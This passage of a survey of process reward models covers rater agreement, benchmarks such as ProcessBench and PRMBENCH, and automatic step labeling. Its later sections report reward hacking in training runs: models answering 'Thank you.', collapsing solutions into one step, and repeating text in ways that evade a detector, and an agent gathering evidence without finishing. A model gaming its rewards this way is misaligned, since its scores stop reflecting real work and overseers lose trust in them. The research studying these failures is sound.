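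When the finished PRM scored solutions, it made little difference whether neutral steps counted as good or bad, but the choice between neutral and negative mattered more during labeling. In the second phase, raters stopped at the first negative step but continued past neutral ones, so a disagreement about one step could change how much of the solution the model learned from. For example, if one rater calls a misleading third step negative, that rater's labels end there, while a rater who calls it neutral goes on to label the fourth step and perhaps the rest of the solution.

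The researchers allowed for ambiguity in their tests by marking every step that a rater could reasonably label as incorrect, so a solution could have more than one right answer. Raters could also flag a step they didn't know how to label, but they rarely did.

### Experts and harder problems

Hiring experts should nearly eliminate disagreement if it comes only from carelessness or a lack of skill. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics to label solutions for *ProcessBench*, a test of how well models find errors in mathematical solutions. The experts had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. They then had to find the earliest error in each solution or conclude that it had none. Unlike OpenAI's raters, they could see a reference solution.

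Three experts judged each solution. If they didn't all agree, the researchers added a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth, until three gave the same verdict. The researchers discarded the solution if no three of the five experts agreed. The problems came from four collections, ranging from grade-school word problems in GSM8K to olympiad problems in Omni-MATH. The table's second and third columns give the share of solutions on which the first three experts all agreed.

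| Problems | Final verdict: there is an error | Final verdict: no error | Right-answer solutions that contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Agreement falls steadily as the problems get harder, for both flawed and sound solutions. The experts said they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, even though they only had to check a given solution.

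The experts agreed less about flawed solutions than about sound ones, partly because all three had to place an error in the same step to agree, whereas a solution with no error could be labeled in only one way. The standard also left room for judgment, since errors included missing justifications as well as wrong calculations and invalid deductions, and mathematicians differ on how much a solution has to spell out. The researchers encouraged the experts to rely on their expertise.

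The columns group solutions by the experts' verdict, not by whether the final answer was right, so they only partly show how a right answer affects agreement. All the solutions judged sound had right answers, but so did 7 of the 207 flawed solutions in GSM8K and 259 of the 759 in Omni-MATH. Some of the decline in agreement on flawed solutions, from 66.7% to 47.8%, could therefore come from errors that didn't make the final answer wrong, which DeepMind's raters had also found hard to agree on. Difficulty must matter too, because agreement also fell by almost 16 percentage points on sound solutions, where the answers were always right.

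The percentages also leave out the pieces raters disagreed about most. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because the experts couldn't settle on a verdict. The first three experts agreed on about two thirds of the 3,400 that remained, or a little under half if the discarded solutions are included.

This is much less agreement than DeepMind reported, even on grade-school problems. If any two raters agree 92% of the time, three raters must all agree at least 88% of the time, because whenever three people split, at least two pairs disagree. In the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the first three experts agreed on about 81% of solutions, even after the discards. This doesn't show that the experts were worse raters, because the projects used solutions by different models and defined errors differently. DeepMind had also removed its least consistent raters and the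 problems they found ambiguous before calculating its figure.

Discarding disputed solutions makes sense for a test, which needs reliable answers. But a model's work still includes steps on which experts can't agree, and someone overseeing the model can learn little from such a test about how to judge them.

### Agreement about summaries

The best available figure for the book project is for whole summaries rather than pieces. Wu and colleagues report that, in the test on 40 books, the two people who had read a book agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries was better. Two people choosing at random between two summaries would agree half the time, so 80% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.6 if there were no ties.

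Wu and colleagues didn't publish a matching figure for comparisons of passage summaries, which made up the training data, so it is unknown whether raters agreed more about small pieces than about whole books. The case for decomposition gives reason to expect that they did.

The recursive summarization paper also gives no figure for how much lower agreement was on composition tasks with less coherent input. More careful raters can't fully compensate for poor input. If the input says "he" and could mean either of two men, one rater may think it means the husband and another the brother. Each can then prefer a different summary and be correct under their own reading.

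### Steps outside mathematics

By 2026, researchers were labeling steps in many other kinds of work, including searching the web and operating computer programs. Some of the agreement figures they published compare people with each other, while others compare people with a model that supplied the labels.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) had two human experts label each step taken by AI agents that used tools such as web search. The experts agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767. The raw agreement is close to DeepMind's 87%, but the kappa is more than twice as high because the verdicts were more evenly spread between categories. The researchers noted that long interactions and tool use made many steps ambiguous and reduced consistency. They also gave the experts model-written material for guidance but told them to verify each step themselves. If both experts saw the same material,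 it may have increased their agreement.

In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people judged whether actions by computer-use agents were in line with the user's task and, if not, in which of three ways they departed from it. Their agreement was 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters. An experienced annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty part of the screen, so the figure covers only the steps that remained. People may disagree more about steps with no clear purpose.

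*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about audio, reports that two people agreed more than 95% of the time on where the errors were in 200 solutions. The researchers sampled these from solutions on which several models had already agreed about every step. They wanted to check whether agreement between models is reliable, and the result is evidence that it is. It doesn't show how often people agree on ordinary solutions, let alone on those where the models disagreed.

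In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a search agent with step labels from the model QwQ-32B. The researchers labeled the steps of 50 attempts by the same criteria and agreed with the model on 84%. This shows that the model's labels often matched the researchers' own, but it doesn't measure how often two people labeling independently would agree.

Kim, Lee and Kim also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, relabel 500 samples by the same rules. Its kappa with QwQ-32B was 0.61 overall, but ranged from 0.82 for final answers to 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for steps in which the agent reasoned about what it had found. They attributed the last figure to the subjectivity of deciding whether a thought adds new and useful information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, and the researchers concluded that QwQ-32B was a trustworthy labeler. Its labels may be good enough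 for training their search agent, but the low agreement on reasoning steps is the most relevant result for supervising an agent's reasoning.

In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 450 automatic labels on the reasoning of a model that writes software tests. They corrected 46 of them, about one in ten. Because they reviewed existing labels instead of labeling from scratch, they may have let doubtful ones stand. They did not report any comparison between two people's labels.

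*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) directly compares judgments of steps and outcomes. An automatic checker judged both whether an agent had completed its task and how well it had gone about it. In all three settings, the checker agreed with people less about the process than about the outcome, which the researchers attributed to process judgments being more subjective. There was disagreement about outcomes too. When an expert reviewed 30 good-looking attempts from an existing collection, 8 turned out to be failures that the collection had counted as successes. In one, the agent was supposed to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose a mattress shown in a phone screenshot.

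## Which wrong steps got past the raters and the models trained on their labels?

A wrong step can get a high score in two ways. A rater may label it correct, and the reward model then trains on a bad example. Or the labels may all be right, and the reward model still scores a new wrong step too highly. Better raters would reduce the first kind of error, but not necessarily the second. Almost all the published evidence is about the models.

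### Five colors, ten outcomes

Lightman and colleagues published four wrong solutions that their large PRM wrongly scored as correct. One is for a problem in which Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one each of blue, green, orange, red and violet. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball from his bag to hers. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents.

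The solution correctly begins by counting 30 possible outcomes, since Alice can choose any of 5 balls and Bob any of 6. The bags match only if Bob returns the color he was given. The next step counts 5 ways to exchange the same color, one for each of the 5 colors. The solution then divides 5 by 30 to get 1/6.

Suppose Alice gives Bob her red ball. His bag now holds six balls, two of them red, and returning either one makes the bags match. The same is true of every other color, so there are 5 × 2 = 10 favorable outcomes, and the answer is 10/30, or 1/3.

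The wrong step counts the colors that Alice and Bob could exchange, although the total of 30 was found by counting balls. Bob's two red balls are separate choices in that total, so this step has to count them separately too. The step sounds reasonable on its own because there are five colors they could exchange. To notice the error, a reader has to compare the step with the line about six balls, four steps earlier.

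In another of the four solutions, the task is to find a number of dogs, x, that makes two ratios equal. The solution correctly reaches −16x + 48x − 4x² = 12x, but then subtracts 12x from the left side only, giving −4x² + 20x = 12x. The next step subtracts 12x again, and the solution arrives at x = 2 instead of 5. The wrong line looks like ordinary algebra. Substituting x = 2 into the original ratios would have exposed the mistake, since they come to 2 and 1.8, but the solution never does this, and a PRM only scores the steps that are there.

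The third solution converts 31/11111 to a decimal by long division. It gets every digit right, 0.0027900279..., but leaves the two zeros out of the repeating part and answers that three digits repeat instead of five. The fourth lists 14 terms of a sequence and states that the sequence repeats every 12 terms, although in the list the first term reappears as the eleventh.

These are failures of the reward model. The researchers marked the errors themselves, and nothing suggests that a rater had approved any of these steps. Raters also had an advantage over the PRM because they could see the correct final answer. A rater who knew that the answer to the ball problem was 1/3 would know that a solution ending in 1/6 had gone wrong somewhere. (When bad reasoning leads to the right answer, the same information gives false reassurance.)

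Four chosen examples don't show how common such failures are. The PRM's top-ranked solution had a wrong answer on 109 of the 500 test problems. For some of these problems, though, the generator may not have written any correct solution for the PRM to choose.

The large PRM was also biased toward labeling steps correct, so when Lightman and colleagues used it to label solutions for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If they measured this bias against human labels, the usual way to check such probabilities, then the PRM was more lenient than the raters whose labels it was trained on.

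### Nobody seems to have counted the bad labels

Experts could measure rater error in PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of step labels, by relabeling a random sample and counting the mistakes. No such audit appears to have been published, so the share of wrong labels is unknown.

*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) comes closest to an audit of the raters' labels. It used a language model to re-examine steps that raters had marked wrong, and dropped the examples where the model disagreed with the rater. This could remove correct steps that had been marked wrong, but it couldn't find wrong steps that raters had missed, because the model didn't re-examine steps marked correct. A disagreement also doesn't show whether the rater or the model was right.

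Other researchers have treated the labels as correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses them as the standard for measuring computed labels, and *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* itself calls them "gold".

OpenAI's procedure suggests that some of the bad labels would come from raters blaming the wrong step. Most of the solutions had wrong final answers, so raters knew there was a mistake to find, but they still had to locate it. In the ball problem, a rater might accept the "five ways" and object two steps later, when the solution gives the answer as 1/6. The miscounted step would then get a positive label, and the later step would get a negative one even though 5 divided by 30 is 1/6. The PRM would learn from two bad labels, although the rater was right to reject the solution.

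The disagreements between DeepMind's raters don't settle the matter either, because the published totals don't show which rater was right.

### Errors planted on purpose

Planting errors in known places is one way around this uncertainty. For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took PRM800K solutions that raters had marked correct throughout and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain a particular kind of flaw. The benchmark has 6,216 test items with 83,456 step labels. Any error the original raters missed would still be labeled correct, but the labels on the planted errors don't depend on those raters. Volunteers who checked a tenth of the items found more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

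The score combines performance on correct and flawed steps, and random guessing scores about 50. People scored 83.8. The best of the 25 models tested at the time, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 68.8, and OpenAI's o1-mini matched it on a smaller sample. The table's last column shows a PRM that Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels in *Stop Summation* (2025).

| What is wrong | People | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | PRM trained on PRM800K |
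|---|---|---|---|
| The step is unnecessary | 80.2 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| The reasoning goes in a circle | 81.7 | 63.8 | 55.2 |
| The step contradicts an established fact | 84.8 | 72.9 | 71.1 |
| The step contradicts another step | 85.0 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| The step uses a rule that doesn't apply here | 81.3 | 71.0 | 64.0 |
| The step is false but sounds very confident | 86.1 | 71.8 | 76.9 |
| A necessary condition is missing | 81.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
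| A subtle change makes a true statement false | 82.1 | 65.7 | 69.2 |
| Nothing (a different, correct solution) | 96.2 | 99.8 | 98.0 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 68.8 | 65.3 |

The PRM did no better than guessing on unnecessary steps, but this isn't necessarily a failure. OpenAI's raters marked such steps as neutral, and PRMs are usually trained to count neutral steps as good.

Among the unsound steps, those with a missing condition were the hardest for both models. For example, dividing both sides of an equation by x is valid only if x isn't zero. A solution that never rules out zero contains no false line, and its division step looks exactly like a valid one.

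The scores also help separate the two kinds of failure. Llemma-PRM800k-7B, another PRM in the test, learned from the same collection of human labels but scored only 52.0 overall, 13 points less than the PRM in the table. The two models are about the same size, but Cheng and colleagues started theirs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a newer model specialized in mathematics. Bad labels can't explain the gap, because both models learned from the same ones, so much of what a PRM misses must depend on the model and how its developers train it.

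Many of the models also tended to call steps correct. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the flawed ones, and another PRM caught 13%. Song and colleagues gave this breakdown for six models, and five of them were more accurate on correct steps than on flawed ones.

The human score is a rough guide. It comes from three volunteers with a bachelor's degree or equivalent, who judged 50 items of each type. Each volunteer handled three of the nine types, so the scores may differ between types partly because different people judged them.

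Some of the labels are also debatable. In one published item, the correct solution computes a product of sines, and GPT-4o added a detour through the formula for a *sum* of sines. The benchmark marks the whole detour as wrong, but the formula is true, and the next two steps apply it correctly. The first false statement is in step 12, which gives the wrong values for a sine and a cosine. Gemini gave that step full marks. ReasonEval-7B gave the formula 79 points out of 100 and the false step 49, so its scores are arguably more accurate than the official labels suggest.

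A PRM's score on this test is a poor predictor of how well it picks right answers. When Song and colleagues had seven PRMs each choose one of eight solutions, their success had almost no correlation with their scores for detecting flawed steps. Math-Shepherd-7B scored 47.0 on the benchmark, below chance, yet chose right answers slightly more often than a PRM that scored 65.5. All seven were within about two and a half points of each other at choosing answers, so their order on that task means little. This narrow spread is also a reason not to infer from a good best-of-N result that a PRM can spot bad steps.

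Newer models are much better at judging single steps. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) planted errors in chains of formal logic, used a program to confirm that each false step didn't follow, and translated the chains into ordinary language. On 100 chains of 7 to 10 steps, GPT-4o classified 48% of the steps correctly, GPT-5 87% and Gemini 3.1 94%.

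Finding the first error was harder. GPT-5 found it in 58% of the chains and Gemini 3.1 in 83%. To do this, a model has to accept every step before the error and then reject the right one. If a model is right about each step 94% of the time, independently, it gets five in a row right only about 74% of the time. No human labels were involved, so rater mistakes can't explain these failures. Both models are general-purpose rather than PRMs trained on raters' verdicts, and errors made from templates may not resemble the ones models make naturally.

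### Gaps in difficult proofs

To study errors that models make naturally on hard problems, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *Hard2Verify* from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most problems asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematical experts, most with advanced graduate training, labeled all 1,860 steps with access to the official solutions, and reviewers then checked the labels three times. This took more than 500 hours, or over 16 minutes per step.

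The experts counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or on a claim the solution hadn't justified. They rejected 42% of the steps. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

Pandit and colleagues describe two errors that the experts caught and a fairly strong open model, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted:

- **An unjustified generalization.** Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they were equal at one point. The polynomials x² and 2x are both 4 when x is 2, for instance, but they are different polynomials. The calculation at the single point can be perfectly correct, and the mistake is in what the solution concludes from it.
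- **An omitted case.** Claude Sonnet 4 had to deal with every number α that isn't an even integer. It wrote α as an odd whole number plus a fraction of at least 2/3. The experts pointed out that this ignores even whole numbers plus a fraction below 1/3, such as 2.1. They also objected that the solution invoked a theorem without specifying the estimate it needed.

If a solution leaves out a case, a reader who checks only whether each statement follows from the one before may find no error. The reader has to know which cases there are to notice that one is missing.

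Weaker models failed by accepting nearly every step. GPT-4.1's published averages imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the best PRMs of the time, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench and 37.3 on these solutions. GPT-5 did best, with an average accuracy of 87% across correct and incorrect steps. Errors tended to be harder to catch in solutions written by stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to catch for all three leading models that Pandit and colleagues compared as checkers.

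These figures measure only what the models miss. The models are scored against the experts' labels, so a model would lose points for finding a gap that reviewers missed in all three rounds.

Experts also apply different standards to a true statement that lacks a justification. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a model trained to flag the first unjustified step, using labels based on Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. During training, the number of solutions in which the model flagged an earlier step than ProcessBench's experts rose from 158 to 379. The researchers thought the different standards explained most of the gap but hadn't tested this directly. Many of those flags would be false alarms by ProcessBench's standard, even though the experts had let through steps that fail the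 stricter one.

### Selecting for steps that look right

A PRM that is rarely wrong can become unreliable when it is used to choose the highest-scoring solution from a large sample, because this selects for steps that the PRM scores highly, whether or not they are right. Suppose one in a thousand solutions to a problem contains an error that the PRM can't detect. A sample of 10 solutions has a 1% chance of including at least one of these. A sample of 1,860, the number OpenAI used, has an 84% chance, and the solution with the undetected error may well get the highest score.

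OpenAI's PRM withstood this pressure on easy problems, judging by final answers. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also had people read the reasoning. In one solution with a correct final answer, the model had calculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318, when it is about 3.847. Larger searches generally found more correct answers, but there were still fewer sound solutions than correct answers. In the experiments on 100 MATH problems, a PRM guided the search step by step, so the flawed steps in the final solutions had got past it. On harder competition problems, the researchers used an outcome reward model to choose among finished solutions, so those results aren't evidence about step scores.

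Training a model on step scores puts more pressure on the scores than using them to choose from a fixed set, because the model learns to produce more of whatever scores well. Cheng and colleagues measured this effect by using scores from their PRM in the table as the only reward while training models on about 8,000 MATH problems. They also recorded whether the final answers were right, without using this in training, to see when the scores and correctness diverged.

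How they combined the scores mattered a lot. Suppose a solution has three harmless remarks about how to approach the problem, each scored +1, followed by a wrong calculation scored −2. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. The first remark gets 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = +1, so training encourages it, while the calculation gets −2. The model learns to make remarks and avoid calculating. Training this way collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average on five mathematics tests had dropped to around 30%, from 39.5% before training.

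Cheng and colleagues then gave the worst step's score to every step up to that one. In the example, all four steps get −2, so the remarks no longer raise the reward. This worked well at first, and the best version of the model averaged 49.3%, slightly more than the 48.3% of a model trained on final answers. But at training step 270, the PRM's scores rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had begun to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, and the PRM scored these replies highly. The researchers saw this kind of failure in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone.

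Mislabeled steps are an unlikely cause. OpenAI's raters had labeled attempts to solve problems, so the PRM's training data probably contained no replies like "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues blamed the PRM's design, since it scores each step without information about whether anything follows. But even a careful rater would have trouble with "Thank you." if asked only whether the step is correct, because it contains no mistake. The reply fails because it offers no solution, and as with the omissions in book summaries, there is no piece to mark as wrong.

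In another version of the training, the model learned to write its entire solution as one step because a formula penalized solutions with more steps. This was not a mistake by the PRM, but it still shows a weakness of step labels, because the model being judged decides where its steps begin and end.

When Cheng and colleagues added outcome supervision by rewarding right answers on a tenth of the problems, training remained stable and the average rose to 53.3%. But in a run with a different model and twice the weight on step scores, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still reached the right answer, and training collapsed within five steps. These solutions passed the answer check, and the PRM didn't penalize the repetition, which its training data hadn't included. The researchers tried withholding the reward from repetitive solutions, but the model learned to repeat itself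 in ways their detector missed.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a similar failure outside mathematics, in which an automatic judge scored the steps of a video-editing agent. After the 30th update, the step scores kept rising while the scores for the finished work fell. The agent kept gathering evidence with its tools but often stopped before committing to a result. To address this, the researchers reduced the weight on step scores to zero between updates 20 and 30. On one set of editing tasks, this improved the agent's score by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for training on outcomes alone.

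## Are human step labels still needed?

Since 2023, researchers have found several ways to train process reward models (PRMs) without paying people to label steps. Human labels are expensive and require expertise, especially for harder mathematics. OpenAI needed PhD students for high-school competition problems, and experts spent over 16 minutes per step on the olympiad-level proofs in Hard2Verify.

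Human labels can also go out of date. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Math-Shepherd* that the step labels in PRM800K, OpenAI's public dataset, were for solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of other models. Developers can recompute automatic labels for each new model, but they would have to hire people again for new human labels.

### Judging a step by what comes after it

Wang, Li and colleagues proposed *Monte Carlo labels*, which require only problems with known answers. To label a step, a program gives a model the solution through that step and has the model finish it several times. The *soft label* is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer. The *hard label* is "correct" if at least one does.

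Suppose a theater has 12 rows of 15 seats, 40 seats are empty, and the question is how many people are in the audience. A solution begins with "12 × 15 = 170". The product is 180, so the step is wrong, and the right answer is 140. The program samples eight continuations. Six subtract 40 from 170 and answer 130. The other two correct the multiplication and answer 140. The wrong step gets a soft label of 2/8, or 0.25, and a hard label of "correct".

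A correct step can also be labeled incorrect. OpenAI's generator simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° successfully only about once in a thousand attempts. Suppose a solution begins by correctly rewriting tan 100° as sin 100° / cos 100°. If this step doesn't improve the generator's chances, there is less than a 1% chance that any of eight continuations will succeed, so the step will almost certainly get a soft label of 0 and a hard label of "incorrect".

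A Monte Carlo label therefore measures the model's chance of success from a given point, which is how Wang, Li and colleagues defined the quality of a step. OpenAI's raters instead judged whether the step itself was correct. The chance of success also depends on the model. A model that is better at catching errors will recover from the wrong multiplication in more of its continuations, so the same wrong step will get a higher label.

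Sampling more continuations can make hard labels worse. If each continuation has a one in four chance of correcting the multiplication, four continuations will give the wrong step a "correct" label 68% of the time, and eight will do so 90% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues labeled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand to check their method. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. When they sampled more, that accuracy fell, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones.

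The hard labels were still useful for choosing answers. Wang, Li and colleagues computed them for about 440,000 solutions and trained PRMs on them. When one of these PRMs chose among 256 solutions from a 67-billion-parameter model, it picked the right answer for 47.0% of MATH problems, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for a majority vote. Wang, Li and colleagues also found that the computed labels did better than PRM800K on MATH. They attributed this to having four times as much data, and to the mismatch between GPT-4's solutions and those of the models they were testing.

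### Computed labels against human labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Alibaba's Qwen team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels to test how well the resulting PRMs could find errors. Two sets used Monte Carlo labels, one from the Math-Shepherd data and one that the team computed for 860,000 solutions using eight continuations per step. The third set came from a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which judged each step of the same 860,000 solutions. The fourth was PRM800K.

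They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, in which human experts had marked the first error, if any, in each solution. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which a PRM finds that error and the share of error-free solutions that it accepts, so a PRM that accepts everything scores 0. The last row of the table shows a PRM that the team later trained on filtered labels.

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
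|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human raters, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo and judge agree | 1,500,000 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |

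The PRM trained on human labels had the best average of the first four PRMs and used the least data. The PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels did better on grade-school problems but far worse on olympiad problems. The human-labeled dataset, PRM800K, contains no olympiad problems, so the PRM trained on it generalized to harder mathematics.

The ranking changed when the PRMs had to choose one of eight solutions and only the final answer counted. The Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels did best among the label types, averaging 65.9% correct answers, compared with 64.9% for the human labels. This makes sense because Monte Carlo labels predict final answers. A simple majority vote did better than either, at 66.2%.

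Automatic step labels are much less useful for finding errors that don't affect the answer. ProcessBench has 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels found the wrong step in an average of 3.8% of these solutions, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on PRM800K's human labels. Catching such errors is one of the main reasons to supervise steps.

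To fix this, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the 860,000 solutions, but a PRM trained on the rest did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter probably helps because the two methods tend to make different mistakes. In the theater problem, two continuations recover from the wrong multiplication, but a judge reading "12 × 15 = 170" only has to check the product.

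The team then filtered 3 million solutions and kept half. The resulting PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for one trained on human labels. It also beat the judge, which scored 61.2 when checking the solutions directly, so the PRM had not simply copied a larger model. The comparison with human labels is uneven because the filtered collection was more than five times as large, but a collection of that size was practical only because no one had to label it by hand.

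### Correcting the computed labels

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, tried to improve Monte Carlo labels without a larger judge. They measured how often the labeling model could solve each problem from scratch. When the model rarely solved a problem, its labels often placed the first error too early, as in the example with tan 100°. The researchers therefore used only problems that the model solved fairly often, and divided each soft label by the model's success rate on that problem. If three of eight continuations succeed on a problem that the model solves 75% of the time, the label rises from 0.375 to 0.5.

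The opposite mistake was common on problems that a strong model usually solved. The model recovered from the first error but failed after a later one, so the label marked the later step. Ding and colleagues therefore used soft labels for the steps just before the apparent error instead of labeling them correct.

Their best PRM, trained on 197,000 samples, scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 for the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. Its advantage came from the easier problems. On OlympiadBench, it scored 45.9, compared with 50.7 for the human-label PRM. It found the first error in more of the flawed solutions there (44.2% compared with 35.7%), but it accepted only 47.8% of the correct solutions, compared with 87.3% for the human-label PRM.

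*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* instead uses a model judge to find continuations that succeed by correcting the step in question, and no longer counts them as successes. In the theater problem, the judge would reject both continuations that answered 140, and the wrong multiplication would be labeled "incorrect". The PRM then trains in several rounds. Whenever its score for a step differs sharply from the label, the score replaces the label in the next round.

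Together, these changes raised the PRM's ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 57.4. The researchers also compared their labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. Ordinary hard labels matched the human ones on 61% to 67% of the steps, depending on the model that wrote the continuations, and the judge's corrections raised this to between 67% and 71%. Wang, Li and colleagues found much higher agreement, 86%, on grade-school problems. Although the corrected labels differed from the human ones on about three steps in ten, the PRM did as well on ProcessBench as one trained on human labels.

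### Labels without an answer key

Monte Carlo labels require a known answer, which a proof doesn't have. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM without answers or step labels. They inserted a plus sign after each step before a possible first error and a minus sign after the error itself, then measured the probability a language model assigned to those signs. The PRM learned to choose the error positions whose signs were most probable. Scoring several solutions together worked better because the earlier ones served as examples for the later ones.

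On ProcessBench, this PRM averaged about 48, compared with 37 when the same language model scored each solution separately. The PRMs trained on PRM800K or on corrected Monte Carlo labels scored higher, though they started from models specialized in mathematics. Gadetsky and colleagues trained on the solutions in PRM800K without the labels. OpenAI had selected most of these solutions using a PRM trained on human labels, so people still influenced the training data indirectly.

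Logic-checking programs offer another way to label steps. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, had models write solutions in formal notation and used the programs Z3 and Isabelle to check each step. Suppose a problem states that it is raining, that rain closes the road, and that a closed road delays the mail. Step 1 uses the rule about rain to conclude that the road is closed. Step 2 concludes that the mail is late, but cites the rule about rain again instead of the rule about closed roads. The program labels step 2 as wrong because its conclusion, though true, doesn't follow from the rule it cites. A Monte Carlo label would probably be positive, since the solution is on its way to the right answer.

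Kamoi and colleagues labeled 40,000 formal steps, and training on them also helped PRMs judge steps written in ordinary language. On ProcessBench, a PRM built on a Qwen2.5 model scored correct steps above incorrect ones 85.8% of the time, up from 75.9%. But training on formal proofs can make a PRM too strict. When one solution rounded 5.444... to 5.44 while looking for a whole number, the PRM lowered its score for that step to 0.68, although the rounding did not affect the answer.

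*LeanPRM* applies formal checking to proofs written in ordinary language. Anthropic's Claude models wrote each sentence of a proof with a matching line in Lean, without feedback on whether the line passed Lean's check. The first line that failed marked the first wrong step, unless another model classified the failure as only a notation error. The final dataset has 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labeled steps.

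Lean checks a formal line exactly, but the line may fail even when the sentence beside it is sound. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 47 proofs labeled as incorrect, without seeing the labels, it found no error in 20 of them. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that mostly came from the formal notation. In each of the two largest groups they kept, Opus 5 still considered 13 of 30 supposedly wrong steps sound.

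### Why DeepSeek set process reward models aside

The methods above make step labels cheaper, but the Chinese company DeepSeek argued against using PRMs in training at all. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train its R1 model to reason at length. For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek rewarded results that a program could verify as correct, such as a final answer that matched the answer key.

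DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project. As *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts, it gave these reasons for dropping them:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct.
- Using a model to reward steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model in training learns to get high scores without doing the task better. Retraining the reward model to keep up adds work.

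R1's success made this a serious practical objection. If checking answers is enough to train a strong reasoning model, a developer has little reason to pay for step labels or risk training against an unreliable PRM.

Defining a step is less of a problem when a system acts in separate units, such as an agent's calls to software tools. Formal checking can help determine whether a step is correct, but only when someone can state the task formally.

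Cheng and colleagues' failed training runs support DeepSeek's concern about reward hacking. But Cheng's team got its best results by combining step scores with some checked answers, so a developer can use both kinds of feedback.

Gadetsky and colleagues found that reward hacking isn't inevitable, at least in short runs with small models. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with only their unsupervised PRM's scores as a reward. Training finished with no sign of hacking, and the model got 82.9% of MATH problems right, compared with 80.1% after training on checked answers. When they used a PRM of the same design trained on PRM800K's human labels, training collapsed within 50 updates. Training another model, Qwen2.5-7B, led to hacking with either PRM. The researchers could not fully explain why the unsupervised PRM was harder to exploit. None of these models had more than 7 billion parameters, so the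 results don't show that PRM scores would be safe in a project as large as R1.

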